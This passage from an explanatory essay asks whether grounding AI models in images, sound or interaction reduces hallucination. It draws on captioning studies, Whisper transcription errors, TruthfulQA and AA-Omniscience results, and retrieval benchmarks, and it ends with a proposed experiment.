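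They also tried making the models output boxes while writing the test captions. This reduced invented objects on Objects365 by up to 2.4 points, but the captions also left out more of the objects that were there. The models still made some strange mistakes. One described a woman in a painting of a vase and oranges, and drew a box for her. Another caption mentioned two elephants, and one of the boxes was correctly placed around an animal, but the animal was a rhino. The model had connected the word "elephant" to the right part of the picture but misidentified what was there.

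Training on referring expressions had mixed effects on the yes/no questions, which ask whether a certain object is in the picture. The correct answer is yes half the time. For the kinds of object that only Objects365 covers, the training lowered all four models' accuracy by 3 to 8 points when the absent objects were chosen at random, but raised it by 2 to 6 points when they were objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture, as a fork does with a plate. This may be because the training made the models answer "no" more often. That would help when a likely object was absent and hurt when the object was present, even if the models had become no better at recognising objects.

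Geigle and colleagues trained small models on less data than many other researchers use, so they can't rule out a benefit at a larger scale. They also relied on automatic scoring, although two quite different measures agreed. Even the basic versions had learned from captioned images, so the experiment shows that closer links between words and image regions added little. It doesn't show that images themselves add nothing, since a text-only model asked to describe a photograph could only guess.

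### Invented speech

Speech recognition is a similar test for sound. OpenAI's Whisper learned to transcribe speech from recordings paired with transcripts, so its training connected words directly to sound. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested it in 2023 and reported in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. They classed 38% of these invented passages as harmful, for example because they added violent content or a false claim about a person.

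Whisper hallucinated more when recordings contained longer stretches without speech. This affected people with aphasia, a disorder that makes it harder to produce language, because they tend to pause for longer. A likely explanation is that Whisper also learned which words tend to follow which, and that these patterns determine more of the output when the recording provides little information.

Something similar may happen with pictures. Geigle and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models invented objects because such objects often appear with the ones shown. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that reasoning at length before answering can make this worse. As the reasoning got longer, the models' attention mechanism gave the image less weight, and the models relied more on patterns common in text. Larger models in the study tended to balance reasoning and perception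 better.

In all these cases, the input contained the evidence, but the model still produced output that was typical rather than true. Tong and colleagues similarly found that a strong association can override a fact a model has learned. Sensory input gives a model better evidence, but the model's learned associations can still override it.

### Do images make text answers more truthful?

The ambitious version of the grounding account predicts that training on images will also improve answers to questions unrelated to images. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported a result in *Sight Beyond Text* that seems to support this prediction. They connected an image encoder to several small language models and trained them on 80,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about pictures. They then removed the visual parts and tested the language models on text alone.

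One of the tests was TruthfulQA, Stephanie Lin and colleagues' collection of questions about common misconceptions. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice version. LoRA is a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged.

| Model | Trained on instructions before? | Before images | After, all parameters trained | After, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
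| LLaMA | No | 34.1% | 35.8% | not tested |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | No | 34.6% | 32.9% | 35.6% |
| LLaMA 2 | No | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% |
| OpenAlpaca-3B | Yes | 34.2% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 47.0% | 35.8% | not tested |
| LLaMA 2-chat | Yes | 44.6% | 41.0% | 44.6% |

In the best result, LLaMA 2 rose by 7.1 points and overtook LLaMA 2-chat, which Meta had trained with over a million human annotations. But Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained further on conversations, lost 11.2 points. After the visual training, Vicuna and LLaMA both scored 35.8%, so the new training seems to have erased whatever Vicuna had gained from the conversations.

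To find out what caused the improvements, Tu and colleagues trained models on the same instructions and answers without the pictures. These models did almost as well. Including the pictures added an average of 2.5 points across tests of truthfulness and ethics. So most of the benefit came from the text, which taught the models how to answer questions, as post-training usually does.

Tu and colleagues reply that the text is still grounded in the world because it describes real pictures, even when the model doesn't receive the pictures. That may be true, but it is also true of much of a text-only model's training data. Geigle and colleagues explain that GPT-4 wrote the long descriptions in this type of dataset from captions and lists of objects. The smaller models may therefore have learned something from GPT-4's answers too.

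The scores also don't measure how much the models know. When Tu and colleagues trained all of LLaMA's parameters, its score rose by 1.7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular myths, but fell by 9 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

### Text-only and multimodal models on the same questions

The models in these experiments are small and old by current standards. For larger ones, the best available comparison is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects including law, health and software. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton; the right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly right. Models have no access to documents or the web, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident.

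The test has its own definition of the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

The rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong out of those it *doesn't answer correctly*, not the share of its answers that are false. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 10, its rate is 10/20, or 50%. If another answers 10 correctly, gets 40 wrong and abstains on 50, its rate is 40/90, or 44%, although it gave four times as many false answers.

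Alibaba's Qwen3 family allows a fairly close comparison because it includes text-only and vision-language models of the same sizes. The table shows hallucination rates from a March 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results.

| Qwen3 model | Text-only | Vision-language | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, standard | 78% | 96% | +18 |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 84% | 93% | +9 |
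| 30 billion, standard | 95% | 93% | −2 |
| 30 billion, reasoning | 87% | 89% | +2 |
| 235 billion, standard | 71% | 89% | +18 |
| 235 billion, reasoning | 89% | 83% | −7 |

The vision-language model had the higher rate in four of the six pairs. Qwen3 Omni, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model that also accepts sound, had a rate of 89%. The paired models probably also differ in their post-training, which could explain the differences in either direction, so these results don't show that images or sound make hallucination worse. But they also don't show the general improvement that the ambitious version predicts.

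The rate can also change a great deal between models that take the same kinds of input:

- GLM-5, a text-only model from the Chinese company Z.AI, had a rate of 34%, compared with 90% for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) attributes the drop to more frequent abstention. GLM-5 actually answered slightly fewer questions correctly (27%, down from 29%).
- DeepSeek V4 Flash, also text-only, had a rate of 96% in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026). In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 84% for a new version with the same size, architecture and accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, from a family that accepts images, had almost the same rate, 85%.
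- Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both accept images and answered about 55% of the questions correctly, but the rate fell from 91% to 50% between them.

GLM-5's 56-point improvement involved no images and is three times the largest gap in any Qwen pair. Based on Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing, we would expect this kind of change if developers began to reward abstention.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version of 3,000 questions, so the newest scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. In the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Both models accept images, but Gemini 3 Pro did too and its rate was 91%, so images are unlikely to explain the low rates.

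Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the new version, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong. That is roughly 57% of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, and this share is its hallucination rate. By that measure it looks far worse than the two Gemini models, although it gets only about one in eight of all the questions wrong.

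A model that can answer few questions can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines the rest. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, at 1%. It must have been unable to answer most of the questions, and it presumably declined nearly all of those.

These comparisons have several other weaknesses as tests of grounding. Companies that train on images often have more data and computing power. Labels such as "text input only" describe what a finished model accepts, not what it was trained on, and a text-only model may have learned from text that a multimodal model wrote. The most important weakness is the use of questions about facts such as the heating value of coal coke, which a photograph doesn't show. There is little reason to expect images to help with such questions unless grounding makes a model more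 truthful in general.

### Giving a model documents

A document can supply the heating value directly. In a common method called retrieval, the system searches for passages using the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model generates an answer from them. This provides epistemic grounding, a connection to a store of knowledge, without requiring the model to have senses or to intend anything by its answer.

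Access to documents reduces hallucination, but many errors remain. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale found that research tools that searched legal databases gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a database. The tools also differed from GPT-4 in other ways, so some of the improvement may not have come from the documents.

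*HalluHard* (2026) tested models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and code. It asked them to cite a source for their factual claims, then checked whether the source existed and supported the claim. Even the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. In many of the remaining errors, the source was real but didn't support what the model had written. Stronger models have come out since, but testers still check for hallucinations. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a legal test that gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

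These percentages can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience, because the two benchmarks count different things. A correct answer with an irrelevant citation can count as a hallucination in *HalluHard* but is marked correct in AA-Omniscience.

Retrieval can fail at several points. If the search finds a page about another Adam Kalai, the model may report the wrong person's birthday. If the page itself is wrong, the answer can match its source and still be false. If the page doesn't mention a birthday, the model may make one up, as some caption models describe a woman who isn't in the painting.

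The knowledge a model gained in training still matters when it can search. Jackson and colleagues note that a model may need to recognise an acronym, for example, before it can search for the right thing. They also suggest that search tools could work well with models that know relatively little but abstain reliably. In their test, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. If a model can tell when it lacks a fact, the system can look it up instead of guessing.

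When a model has retrieved the right page and still misreports it, it may not have understood the page. Someone who thinks text-only training leaves out meaning could cite these errors as support. This is a better argument than blaming missing grounding for a wrong birthday, because here the model has the fact. But a lack of images can't explain the errors of Claude Opus 4.5, which accepts images. The captioning models also misreported pictures in their input, so the problem isn't specific to text.

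### Is a captioned photograph enough?

Defenders of the grounding account can reply that none of these models has had the right kind of contact with the world. A captioned photograph is a recording that somebody else chose and described, whereas a child can pick up a cup, drop it, ask what it is called and see whether an adult is looking at the same thing. Bender and Koller's example of Dutch children who watch German television without learning German fits this reply.

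This is a reasonable reply to the experiments with images, but it makes the account less useful for explaining hallucination in current models. If only interaction and joint attention count, then GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and the Gemini models all lack what is needed, so that lack can't explain why one has a hallucination rate of 90% and another 34%. The reply is also stricter than Bender and Koller's position in 2020, when they welcomed training on photographs paired with text.

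It is still possible that interaction would reduce hallucination further. To test this, researchers could make four copies of one text-only model and give each the same amount of additional training:

1. One copy learns from photographs with their captions.
2. Another receives the same photographs and captions, but randomly mismatched.
3. Another controls a robot, real or simulated, and talks with a partner about things they are both attending to.
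4. The last copy receives only detailed written records of the robot's experiences and conversations.

All four copies would then get the same post-training. The researchers would ask them about scenes in front of a camera, everyday objects, and arbitrary facts such as birthdays, and would always let them abstain. They would report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so that a more cautious model wouldn't be mistaken for a better-informed one. The camera questions would be a fair test of only the first and third copies, but all four could answer the others.

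The mismatched captions would show whether any benefit of images comes from the link between picture and text or only from extra training. The written records would help separate the effect of interacting with objects from the effect of reading about those interactions. If the robot copy made fewer errors about everyday objects than the copy that had only read about the robot's experiences, then something about the interaction itself helped, or the records left something out.

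The birthday questions would test the ambitious version of the account, because neither copy's additional training would include the dates. If the robot copy learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge by acting and being corrected, it should abstain more often than the copy that read the records. On the statistical account, the two should give about the same number of wrong birthdays, since neither gained any information about the dates and both had the same post-training.
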